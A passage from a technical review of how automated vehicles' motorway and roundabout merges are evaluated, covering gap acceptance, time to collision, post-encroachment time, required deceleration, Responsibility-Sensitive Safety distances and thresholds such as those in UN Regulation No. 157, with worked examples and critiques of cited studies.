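| *Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway on-ramps* | Lead and lag gaps in metres, with the distance left on the ramp |
| Bham | Lead and lag gaps in seconds |
| Klitzke and colleagues | Merge in front of, behind or between vehicles, or with none nearby |
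| FHWA | Merge ahead of, behind or within a line of vehicles |

Klitzke, Gimm and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data*, sorted merges on a German motorway by the order in which vehicles passed the same points on the road. They also expressed where each merge began and ended as a fraction of the acceleration lane, so that researchers can compare ramps of different lengths. *Comparing Merging Behaviors of Drivers with Vehicles Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025), a driving-simulator study by the US Federal Highway Administration, recorded whether people merged ahead of, behind or between the vehicles of an automated convoy, and how long they took. Categories based on vehicle order are useful for studying who goes first, but they put a vehicle that enters 2 m in front of the follower in the same group as one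 that enters 30 m in front.

It is better to report the distances ahead and behind separately than as a single ratio, which doesn't show the size of the gap. In the example merge, the lead gap is 43% of the 35 m of free space, but a vehicle with 1.5 m ahead and 2 m behind would have the same ratio. The three speeds should be reported too, because the other quantities can all be calculated from them and the two distances.

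### The cost of caution

An evaluator has to measure how often a vehicle refuses gaps and how long it waits, because a vehicle that refuses every gap looks perfectly safe on the other measures. It never collides while merging, and it records no low TTC or tight gap position.

A vehicle with a larger critical gap refuses more gaps before it merges, and the average number can be calculated if vehicles arrive at random. The share of headways longer than h seconds is then e^(−qh), where q is the number of vehicles per second. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, q is 1/3 and 26% of headways exceed 4 seconds. If p is the share of headways longer than the critical gap, a waiting vehicle refuses (1 − p)/p gaps on average before it accepts one.

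| Headway needed | Share long enough | Gaps refused on average | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 37% | 1.7 | 2 s |
| 4 s | 26% | 2.8 | 4 s |
| 6 s | 14% | 6.4 | 13 s |
| 8 s | 7% | 13.4 | 32 s |

Doubling the required gap from 4 to 8 seconds multiplies the average wait by more than seven. Real traffic is less random than the formula assumes. Vehicles in one lane rarely follow as closely as the formula allows, and they tend to travel in groups with longer gaps in between. The figures therefore show how quickly the wait grows as the required gap increases, but they don't predict the wait on any particular road.

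They also assume that the vehicle stands still while traffic passes, as at a roundabout. A vehicle on an acceleration lane encounters far fewer gaps. If it drives 375 m at 25 m/s beside traffic moving at 30 m/s, the traffic gains only 75 m on it. The average spacing at 1,200 vehicles an hour is 90 m, so on average fewer than one vehicle overtakes it. Slowing to 15 m/s would let about four go by, but the larger speed difference would make each gap harder to enter.

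A vehicle that is too cautious at the start of the lane can reject gaps until it has to stop at the end, where merging is harder. Accelerating from rest to 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds, and a follower holding 30 m/s would gain 225 m on the merging vehicle. The merging vehicle would therefore need a lag gap of at least 7.5 seconds, and only about 8% of headways in the random traffic are that long.

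Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, use the random-traffic formula to weigh this trade-off in an automated vehicle's merging software. An early merge takes place at a lower speed, which disturbs the traffic more and raises the risk of a crash. A later merge is smoother but leaves less lane in which to find a gap. They set the headway that the vehicle needs at:

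Required headway = response time + (motorway speed + merging speed) / maximum deceleration

With a response time of 1 second and a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the example merge would need a headway of 7.9 seconds, because the rule effectively leaves enough time to brake to a standstill at both ends of the gap. The headway in the example is 1.5 seconds. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, only 7% of headways are as long as the rule requires, and human drivers on Interstate 80 accepted much shorter ones, so a vehicle that followed the rule strictly would struggle to join a busy motorway.

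Missed gaps, as a measure of caution, belong in the same table as measures of risk. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins*, by Puphal, Probst and colleagues at Honda (2023), simulates a vehicle turning right from a side road into traffic moving at 10 m/s. The researchers counted the gaps it missed and measured its smallest distance to the vehicles ahead and behind. Their planner weighs predicted risk against the benefit of making progress. When they raised the weight on the benefit, the vehicle missed fewer gaps and the one behind came closer, but always stayed at least 15 m away.

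They compared it with an extension of the Intelligent Driver Model. In 37% of that planner's runs, two vehicles came within 1 m of each other, which the researchers counted as an accident. The planner would accept a gap, fail to accelerate quickly enough because of the bend, then abandon the gap and stop in the path of the traffic. Both planners accepted gaps that averaged between 4 and 7 seconds, so nobody could have told from gap size which planner was dangerous.

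### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's vehicles

Human drivers might accept smaller gaps when they cut in front of an automated vehicle if they expect it to give way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, May 2026) tested this idea on 25,906 recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each 9.1 seconds long. Waymo's vehicles made the recordings on US roads, including the movements of the surrounding traffic.

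A program searched for vehicles that moved sideways into a lane just ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo vehicle and 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers. The gap is the distance from the rear of the vehicle cutting in to the front of the vehicle behind it, and corresponds to the lag gap in the example merge.

| Measure at entry | In front of the Waymo vehicle | In front of a human driver |
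|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed difference | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The 1.99 m difference in median gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 5.76 × 10⁻⁸), but the two groups overlap heavily. If someone picked one cut-in from each group at random, the one in front of the Waymo vehicle would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time. The difference persisted among cut-ins in front of vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 m.

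Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a vehicle they know will yield, or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and unconsciously adjusted what they consider safe. The researchers conclude that cut-ins in front of automated vehicles carry a higher risk, partly because drivers approach these vehicles at "higher closing speeds".

The paper's figures do not support that last point. The paper defines the speed difference as the speed of the vehicle cutting in minus the speed of the vehicle behind, so the positive median of 6.9 km/h means that the vehicle cutting in was usually faster and the gap was opening. One of the paper's graphs is consistent with this. So is the fact that TTC was undefined in 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo vehicle, since TTC is defined only when the vehicle behind is faster. Elsewhere, however, the paper treats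 the same difference as a closing speed, and in one place it attributes the undefined values to the Waymo vehicle being at least as fast as the other. If the Waymo vehicle had been faster, TTC would have been defined. The sign convention seems inconsistent, and most of the numbers suggest that the vehicles cutting in were pulling away.

A smaller gap can therefore be safer than a larger one, depending on the vehicles' relative speeds. A vehicle that enters 7.58 m ahead and travels 6.9 km/h (1.9 m/s) faster is more than 11 m ahead after 2 seconds. In the example merge, the lag gap shrinks from 20 m at entry to 10 m after 2 seconds if nobody changes speed. The 7.58 m gap still leaves little room if the vehicle cutting in brakes. At these speeds, the Waymo vehicle would have had a time gap of roughly 0.6 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with about 1 second for the human drivers. However,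 the Waymo vehicle typically slowed by only 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after entry, an average deceleration of about 0.3 m/s², which is barely noticeable.

The paper illustrates its results with a cut-in in which the other driver entered 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo vehicle and then braked sharply. The gap shrank to 5.0 m, and TTC fell to 1.1 seconds. The gap at entry was close to the median, but the Waymo vehicle was already closing on the other car, which happened in fewer than one in ten cases. The example shows how a moderate-looking gap can become dangerous, but it isn't a typical cut-in.

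Gaps below 5 m made up 9.1% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo vehicle and 14.4% of those in front of human drivers. This also suggests that drivers were not taking advantage of the automated vehicle, which would probably have led to more of these short gaps. The researchers suggest that the Waymo vehicle's reliable braking prevents such gaps from lasting. Speed could also explain the difference, because people leave shorter gaps in slow traffic and the cut-ins in front of human drivers were slower. The speed-matched comparison gives only medians, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

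The largest problem, as in TU Delft's example, is that the program recorded only completed cut-ins. The study therefore has accepted gaps but no rejected ones, and cannot estimate a critical gap for either group. Differences in the available gaps could produce the same result. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo vehicle tends to keep a longer distance to the vehicle ahead, which could create the space for these cut-ins. The program also required the front of the vehicle cutting in to be within 25 m of the vehicle behind. For a car 5 m long, this excludes any gap above about 20 m and makes both medians smaller than they would be for all cut-ins.

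Some of the measurements also need checking. In front of the Waymo vehicle, the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 m, but the median gap at entry is 7.58 m. The smallest distance during a lane change cannot exceed the gap at entry, so at least one of these figures is not what the paper describes. The same discrepancy appears for human drivers. The median lane change also lasted only 0.6 seconds, close to the program's minimum of 0.5, which suggests that the program often captured only part of the manoeuvre.

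There is still fairly good evidence that drivers who cut in front of Waymo's vehicles left somewhat less distance behind them, but little evidence about why they did so or whether it was more dangerous. The researchers nevertheless recommend that automated vehicles keep at least 2 m more space when there is traffic in the next lane. This would give the vehicle more time if someone cuts in and brakes, but it would also enlarge the gap and might lead more drivers to take it.

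## Adding measures for what time to collision misses

In the example merge, the follower enters at 108 km/h only 20 m behind another vehicle, and would have almost no time to respond if that vehicle braked hard. Its TTC at entry, 4.0 seconds, seems comfortable because TTC does not account for this danger. TTC also omits how hard the follower has to brake, and encounters in which two vehicles narrowly miss each other without ever being on a collision course. Evaluators have other measures for each of these, but those measures are also incomplete.

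### Time gap

The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed of the vehicle behind:

Time gap = d / v₂

In the example merge, the time gaps are the lag and lead gaps in seconds: 20/30 = 0.67 for the follower and 15/25 = 0.6 for the merging vehicle.

If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision as long as its driver reacts within the time gap. Few drivers react within 0.67 seconds, and the follower has even less time because it is faster than the merging vehicle. For the two cars 3 m apart at 25 m/s, which have no TTC, the time gap is 0.12 seconds.

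The time gap's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the speed of the vehicle ahead. The follower's time gap would still be 0.67 seconds whether the merging vehicle entered at 35 m/s and was pulling away or entered at 10 m/s and was one second from a collision. Westhofen therefore rates the time gap as good at identifying dangerous situations but poor at excluding harmless ones. Some countries fine drivers for short time gaps, but their limits differ, and 0.67 seconds would be too short in Germany but acceptable in Austria.

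Short time gaps are common just after a merge, so an evaluator should also record how long they last. If nobody changes speed, the merging vehicle's time gap to the leader doubles to 1.2 seconds within 5 seconds as the leader pulls away, but the time gap behind it shrinks. Even the prompt follower from the TTC examples, who brakes at 2 m/s² after one second, ends up only 8.75 m behind at 25 m/s, a time gap of 0.35 seconds. TTC is undefined from then on, although the follower still has to drop back before the danger is over.

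### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a conflict area and another entering it:

PET = time the second road user enters − time the first road user leaves

At a roundabout, the conflict area is where the entering and circulating paths meet. On a motorway, the two vehicles share a lane from the merge onwards, so the evaluator has to choose a line across that lane. Suppose the line is where the merging vehicle's rear bumper is at the moment of entry. A follower that doesn't slow down reaches the line 20/30 = 0.67 seconds later, so PET equals the time gap.

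PET depends on where the evaluator draws the line. At the merge point, it is 0.67 seconds for the prompt, gentle and late followers, since none of them brakes within the first second. If neither vehicle changed speed, PET would be 0.33 seconds at a line 50 m further along and zero at 100 m, where the vehicles would collide. An evaluator who treats the whole merging zone as the conflict area gets no PET value, because both vehicles are in it at once.

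PET is more useful at roundabouts. If a vehicle enters half a second after a circulating car has cleared the entry, the two may never have been on a collision course, but PET still measures how narrowly they missed each other. It uses only the times at which the vehicles passed, so it requires no assumption about what either driver would have done next.

PET can be calculated only after an encounter is over. Salah and colleagues point out that an operator can count low values over time but cannot use PET to warn a driver during the encounter. Emergency braking can also make PET misleadingly high. If a circulating driver brakes almost to a stop to avoid an entering vehicle and then pulls away again, PET may be several seconds even though the vehicles nearly collided.

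Predicted PET solves part of this problem. The evaluator assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and path, and calculates the time between the first vehicle leaving the conflict area and the second arriving. If an entering vehicle would clear the area in 2.0 seconds and a circulating car would arrive in 2.8 seconds, the predicted PET is 0.8 seconds. If the circulating driver then brakes and arrives after 5.0 seconds, the observed PET is 3.0 seconds. Reporting both values shows that the vehicles passed well apart only because the circulating driver braked.

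### Required deceleration

Required deceleration (DRAC) is the constant braking that the vehicle behind would need to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead kept its speed:

DRAC = (v₂ − v₁)² / (2d)

The follower in the example merge would have to brake at 5²/(2 × 20) = 0.63 m/s² to match the merging vehicle's speed just as the distance between them reached zero. This is mild braking, in the lowest of five grades on a scale that Westhofen reproduces.

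Published formulas differ. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) leaves out the factor of 2, which would give 1.25 m/s² for the same merge. An evaluator has to check which formula was used before comparing a vehicle with published results.

Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so it can differ between merges with the same TTC. The entry at 10 m/s, 80 m ahead of the follower, has the same TTC as the example merge but requires the follower to brake at 2.5 m/s².

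The formula assumes that the follower brakes immediately. If it keeps its speed for one second first, the required deceleration rises to 0.83 m/s². After 2 seconds it is 1.25 m/s², after 3 seconds 2.5 m/s² and after 3.5 seconds 5 m/s². A distracted driver may therefore have to brake hard in a merge that would otherwise need only gentle braking. The required deceleration is also higher if the merging vehicle slows down. If that vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² on entry, the follower has to brake at 3.63 m/s² from the same moment.

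Like TTC, required deceleration gives no warning when neither vehicle is gaining on the other. A variant called deceleration to safety time reduces this problem by requiring the vehicle behind to keep a chosen time gap t:

DST = (v₂ − v₁)² / (2(d − v₁t))

The follower would have to brake at 1.67 m/s² to stay half a second behind the merging vehicle. It could not stay a full second behind however hard it braked, because a one-second gap at 25 m/s is 25 m and only 20 m is available.

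Whether a vehicle can achieve a given deceleration depends on its brakes and the road. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the maximum available. For the follower, it is about 0.08 on a dry road that allows 8 m/s² and 0.63 on ice that allows only 1 m/s². At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. The crash potential index also accounts for uncertainty in the maximum available deceleration. It is the probability at each moment that the required deceleration exceeds this maximum, averaged over the encounter.

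### How hard the follower actually brakes

Required deceleration describes what a follower needs to do, while recorded braking shows what the follower did. The two can be compared for the three followers in the example merge:

| Follower | Required when braking starts | Actual braking | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.83 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 8.75 m |
| Gentle | 0.83 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 2.5 m |
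| Late | 1.25 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3.75 m |

The gentle driver braked most lightly but came closest to a collision. A follower who never noticed the merging vehicle and hit it would score zero for braking. Actual braking therefore measures the burden on other drivers, but it can't measure danger on its own. It helps to compare actual braking with the braking required. The gentle driver braked only 1.2 times as hard as necessary, while the prompt driver braked 2.4 times as hard as necessary.

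The speed the follower loses also measures this burden. It is 5 m/s in all three cases, because each follower must slow from 30 to 25 m/s. The merging vehicle controls this loss much more directly than the follower's braking, since entering at 28 m/s would have cut the loss to 2 m/s.

How abruptly a driver brakes also matters, and jerk measures this as the rate at which acceleration changes. A driver who goes from no braking to braking at 2 m/s² in half a second has an average jerk of 4 m/s³. High jerk can be a sign that a driver was surprised, but it appears only after the driver has reacted. Westhofen therefore rates it as useful for analysing recordings but poor for judging danger as it develops.

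It can be hard to tell whether the merging vehicle caused the braking. The follower may be slowing for a queue further ahead, or may have lifted off the accelerator two seconds before the merging vehicle crossed the line. An evaluator should start recording the follower's speed several seconds before entry and check what the leader was doing. If the follower changed lanes to get out of the way, it may not have braked at all, even though the merge forced it to act.

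### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which aimed to ensure that an automated vehicle never causes a collision. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving systems. They accepted that no vehicle can rule out being hit, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway has nowhere to go if another driver swerves into it.

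The central rule is a minimum distance between two vehicles in a lane. It must be long enough for the vehicle behind to stop safely in an unfavourable case: the vehicle ahead brakes hard without warning, and the vehicle behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The distance is:

d_min = v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₁²/(2B)

Here ρ is the response time, a the maximum acceleration during that time, b the braking expected of the vehicle behind, and B the hardest braking expected of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

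Suppose the follower in the example merge has a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², and that it brakes at 4 m/s² while the merging vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s². During its response time, the follower travels 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs 124.0 m to stop, while the merging vehicle stops within 39.1 m. The safe distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 39.1, or about 100 m, but the actual distance is 20 m.

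This is consistent with the low required deceleration of 0.63 m/s² because the two measures are based on different assumptions. DRAC is the braking needed if the merging vehicle continues at 25 m/s, whereas the RSS distance is the room needed to avoid a collision if it makes an emergency stop. If the merging vehicle did brake at 8 m/s² on entry, a follower that responded after half a second and braked just as hard would hit it at a closing speed of 9 m/s. Such emergencies are rare, so a breach of the safe distance does not mean that a collision was likely.

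The merging vehicle is also too close to the leader. It is 15 m behind, but with the same values RSS requires about 52 m. A gap that satisfied RSS on both sides would be about 157 m long, including the merging vehicle, compared with 40 m in the example. In random traffic at 1,200 vehicles an hour, only about 17% of headways would be long enough.

RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. This distance leaves a small margin between the vehicles even if both drift towards each other during the response time and then steer to stop drifting. A situation counts as dangerous only if the vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so driving alongside someone in the next lane is acceptable.

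The sideways rule gives an early warning in the sideswipe example, where the follower is 3 m behind and the merging vehicle moves across at 1 m/s from 1.7 m away. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and the sideways values in Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, the minimum sideways distance is 1.4 m. The situation becomes dangerous 0.3 seconds after the merging vehicle starts to move across, which is 1.4 seconds before the sides touch.

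The order in which the distances become too short determines who has to act. In a lane change, the vehicles are often too close lengthwise before either moves sideways, which is harmless while they stay in separate lanes. The danger starts when one vehicle moves across, so it must stop moving sideways. In the example merge, the merging vehicle would therefore be at fault even if the follower hit it from behind. Under the rule in *AETHER*, it would not be at fault, because a moving vehicle is cleared of blame when a faster one hits it from behind.

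Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* explains that, under RSS, a following driver who did nothing wrong should still brake moderately to end the danger. Where one route has priority, as at a roundabout, a vehicle without priority must either be able to stop before it enters or enter far enough ahead for the other vehicle to stop behind it. In the second case, the vehicle with priority must brake if necessary, because right of way under RSS is something that other drivers give.

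### How much the parameters matter

The safe distance for the follower varies widely with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while responding | 88 m |
| Merging vehicle brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 61 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 38 m |
| Follower takes 2 seconds to respond | 189 m |
| Intel's suggested values for a human follower | 199 m |

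Intel suggests a response time of 1 second for the automated vehicle and 2 seconds for everyone else, with a maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s². Its braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and using that value would raise the starting distance from 100 to 113 m. Intel warns that a large difference between the two braking values makes it impossible to take part in dense traffic.

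Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off. If the vehicle ahead could brake infinitely hard, a driver would have to treat every car in front as stationary, so they wanted regulators to set reasonable values for such assumptions. They also rejected the rule that a lane change should never affect anyone else, because a vehicle that obeyed it would block traffic. Yet at the 100 m their formula requires here, the follower's TTC would be 20 seconds, and the merge would hardly affect the follower at first.

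Other researchers have found the distances too long. Ahn and Kim (2022), in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, report that most simulation studies found RSS safe but harmful to traffic flow. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) also calls the rule overly conservative and tests a shorter distance on recordings of car-following in Shanghai. Bham estimated an average critical lag gap of 1.26 seconds for drivers in California, or 38 m at the follower's speed, so many ordinary human merges would breach the rule with its starting values.

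The conclusion that 20 m is too short in the example merge depends less on the assumptions than the required distance does. Even if the follower braked at 8 m/s² and did not accelerate while responding, it would need 32 m. For 20 m to be enough, it would also have to respond in less than a tenth of a second.

Under other conditions the rule may not be cautious enough. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that varying road conditions and uncertain measurements make it difficult to guarantee safety without being too restrictive. If the follower were on a wet road and could brake at only 3 m/s², the safe distance would be 142 m, so a gap of 100 m would be too short.

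The guarantee also fails when another driver breaks the rules. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) simulated cut-ins from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The vehicle cutting in started up to 60 m ahead, was slower than the follower and never adjusted its speed. A follower that used RSS collided in 5.3% of the low-speed cases and 10.4% of the high-speed ones, while a follower that used the regulation's model of a human driver collided in 25.5% and 26.9%. These percentages are not estimates of collision rates on real roads, because the simulations covered a fixed range of speeds and distances that included cut-ins where no driver could have avoided a collision.

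RSS classifies a distance as either safe or unsafe, and the result can switch back and forth when a vehicle is close to the limit. Reporting the actual distance as a share of the safe distance avoids this and also shows how far the vehicle is from the limit. In the example merge, the share is 20% for the follower and 29% for the leader. These figures depend on the RSS parameters, so an evaluator has to publish both. For example, the follower's share would be 52% if it could brake at 8 m/s².

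### A merging measure tested on near-miss video

Required deceleration covers one response by one vehicle, but vehicles in a merge can avoid a collision in several ways. The follower in the example could brake at 0.63 m/s², the merging vehicle could accelerate at 0.63 m/s², or each could do half. If the merging vehicle accelerated to 30 m/s, it would eventually catch up with the leader, so the easiest response can depend on all three vehicles.

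Imaseki and colleagues based their measure for merging on the reaction needed to avoid a predicted collision. They chose merging because accidents are much more frequent where roads join than on the main carriageway, and because few researchers had analysed it mathematically. Under their measure, a merge can count as safe even if the vehicles are on a collision course, provided that a driver could easily avoid the collision.

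The researchers applied the measure to sample merges from their near-miss video, and it distinguished critical situations from ones in which drivers could easily avoid a collision. They also worked through an example of using it to assess an automated vehicle. In an earlier study, Imaseki, Sugasawa and colleagues had used near-miss video to check indicators for rear-end and cut-in collisions.

Real video is a better test than simulated merges alone, because the drivers' mistakes and reactions are genuine. But a measure can easily separate clearly dangerous merges from clearly safe ones, and doing so does not show that it ranks borderline merges correctly or that merges with worse scores are more likely to end in crashes. A database of near misses also gives little evidence of how often the measure would raise false alarms in uneventful traffic.

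### Comparing the leader and the follower

Most measures describe one pair of vehicles, but moving away from the follower can bring the merging vehicle closer to the leader. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal developed a score from −1 to 1 that compares the same measure calculated for the leader and for the follower. A positive score means a larger safety margin to the leader, a negative score means a larger margin to the follower, and zero means the margins are equal.

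They used four measures. One of them, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD), is the distance that would remain if both vehicles braked to a standstill at 3.3 m/s² and the one behind started a second later. A negative value means that they would collide. The four measures give these values for the example merge, with the factor of 2 restored in required deceleration:

| Measure | To the leader | To the follower |
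|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 0.6 s | 0.67 s |
| PICUD | 14 m | −52 m |
| Required deceleration | 0 | 0.63 m/s² |
| Inverse TTC | −0.20 per second | 0.25 per second |

The time gap is slightly shorter on the leader's side, but every measure that includes the speed of the vehicle ahead shows more danger on the follower's side. An evaluator who used only one measure could judge either side more dangerous, depending on the measure chosen.

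Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal applied their method to 199 lane changes by cars on Interstate 80 in California, all with time gaps below 2 seconds both ahead and behind. All four measures showed a larger margin to the leader than to the follower. In 156 cases the car changing lanes was on a collision course only with the follower, and in 32 only with the leader. They concluded that drivers strongly prefer to keep more room ahead than behind.

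Speed is another possible explanation. Of the 199 lane changes, 168 were to the left, where traffic in the United States is usually faster. A driver moving into a faster lane tends to be slower than both the leader and the follower, as in the example merge, and is then on a collision course only with the follower. This would happen even if drivers had no preference about where to enter the gap. The sample also excluded vehicles joining from the on-ramp, whose drivers have less choice about when to move across.

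The published formula for scoring time gaps also appears to contain an error. It gives 0.41 for an equal split, which should score zero, and 0.34 for the example merge, where the time gap to the leader is shorter. Squaring the sine would correct this and give −0.10 for the example merge. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their time gap result is biased towards the leader. That might help explain why Bham, who studied lane changes on the same motorway, found slightly more time behind than ahead. The count of collision courses does not depend on the formula.

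In tests of an automated vehicle, reporting the measures at the same moment for both the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind shows whether the planner improved one margin at the expense of the other. Any combined score should be reported with the two original values, because time gaps of 0.2 seconds ahead and behind would score the same as time gaps of 2 seconds.

### Matching measures to conflicts

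Salah and colleagues conclude that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. They also distinguish measures available during an encounter from those that can only be calculated afterwards. The table applies both ideas to merging.

| Conflict | During the encounter | Afterwards | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the leader | Time gap, modified TTC, RSS distance | Hardest braking by the merging vehicle | A short time gap may be harmless if the leader is pulling away |
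| With the follower | TTC, required deceleration, time gap, RSS distance | Follower's actual braking and loss of speed | The follower may be reacting to someone else |
| Sideswipe | Two-dimensional TTC, RSS sideways distance | Smallest sideways distance while alongside | Small errors in sideways speed change the result |
| Crossing at a roundabout | Predicted PET, two-dimensional TTC | Observed PET, braking by the circulating driver | The circulating vehicle may leave before the paths meet |

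## Setting thresholds and combining the measures

At entry, the follower in the example merge has a TTC of 4.0 seconds, a time gap of 0.67 seconds and a required deceleration of 0.63 m/s². An evaluator has to choose a threshold to decide whether the merge was a near miss. The threshold can be a fixed value from earlier research or one derived from human driving on similar roads. The evaluator can also ask whether a competent driver could have avoided a collision.

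### Fixed values

Laughter counts a TTC below 1.5 seconds or a required deceleration above 3.4 m/s² as dangerous. Both values are common in traffic research but come from settings unlike a motorway merge.

The 1.5-second threshold comes from observers at urban junctions in the 1970s. The Swedish technique at first classed a conflict as serious if a road user was less than 1.5 seconds from a collision when evasive action began, regardless of speed. Its developers later switched to a limit that rises with speed, but the fixed value remained in use elsewhere, including as the default in the US government's conflict-analysis software. Researchers now often apply it to the minimum TTC, which is never higher than the TTC when evasive action begins, so the same threshold includes more encounters than it did originally.

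The 3.4 m/s² figure matches the braking rate that US road designers assume when they calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see to stop. About 90% of drivers brake harder than this for an unexpected obstacle. If a merge requires more than 3.4 m/s², some drivers would therefore not brake hard enough, although a car on a dry road can brake at more than twice that rate.

Required deceleration is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so the follower reaches both limits at the same moment only when the closing speed is 10.2 m/s. At lower closing speeds, it reaches the TTC limit first. At 5 m/s, as in the example merge, the follower reaches a TTC of 1.5 seconds when it is 7.5 m away and needs to brake at only 1.67 m/s². At 20 m/s, it reaches the deceleration limit of 3.4 m/s² first, when it is still 59 m away and the TTC is 2.9 seconds.

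Fixed thresholds make studies comparable, and a developer cannot adjust them after seeing the results. But the number of near misses depends heavily on the threshold. The prompt, gentle and late followers have minimum TTCs of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.9 seconds. None of them counts as a near miss at a threshold of 1.5 seconds, one does at 2.0 seconds and two do at 2.5 seconds.

### Values from human driving

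In *Research on Safety Testing and Evaluation Methods for Autonomous Vehicles*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) took their values from drivers at an expressway entrance. They extracted data on 507 vehicles from 80 minutes of drone video and measured each one's TTC, PET, distance to the vehicle ahead and lane-change time.

They then sorted the vehicles into groups by fuzzy clustering. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1, calculated how similar each pair of vehicles was, and grouped vehicles whose similarity passed a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that produced compact, well-separated groups. From the results they derived a best value for each measure: 4.0 seconds for TTC, 3.4 seconds for PET, 17 m for distance and 2.3 seconds for the lane change. They do not explain why these values are best.

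Values like these suit the road they came from. Most vehicles at this entrance averaged 13 to 19 m/s, and at 16 m/s a distance of 17 m is a time gap of about 1.1 seconds. At 25 m/s, the speed of the merging vehicle in the example, the same distance is a gap of only 0.7 seconds, so an evaluator should not use the 17 m value for a faster motorway.

The best values also describe typical driving, not the point where danger begins. Most of the TTCs at this entrance were between 1.5 and 5 seconds, so using 4.0 seconds as a danger threshold would classify many ordinary merges as near misses.

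A low percentile of the minimum TTC in human merges is a better danger threshold. Suppose 5% of human merges on a road have a minimum TTC below 1.8 seconds. An automated vehicle that falls below 1.8 seconds in 2% of its merges there has close encounters less often than people do. The drawback is that 5% of human merges count as near misses by definition, whether the local drivers are careful or reckless.

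### Cut-ins that an automated vehicle must handle

An automated vehicle, here the follower, cannot prevent every collision when another driver cuts in front of it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) therefore defines the cut-ins in which the vehicle must avoid a collision. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

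It must avoid a collision if the vehicle cutting in keeps a constant, lower speed, if that vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if:

TTC at intrusion > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The TTC at intrusion is the TTC at the moment the other vehicle's nearest front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The first term is the TTC needed to lose the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second in effect allows 0.35 seconds before the brakes act.

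If the follower in the example merge were automated, the limit would be 5/12 + 0.35 = 0.77 seconds. Its TTC is 4.0 seconds at entry and, at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, would still be about 3.7 seconds when the tyre reached the 0.3 m mark. Both values are well above the limit, so the follower would have to avoid this collision.

| Closing speed | TTC limit | Distance at that TTC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
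| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

Unlike a fixed TTC, this limit rises with the closing speed. But it is the shortest TTC at which prompt, hard braking can prevent a collision, so it is a poor threshold for counting near misses. If the merging vehicle's tyre reached the 0.3 m mark when the vehicle was 4.5 m ahead of the follower, the TTC would be 0.9 seconds. The regulation would require an automated follower to avoid the collision, but a human driver who noticed the cut-in only at that moment and took a second to react would hit the merging vehicle before braking.

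### Limits for the vehicle that changes lanes

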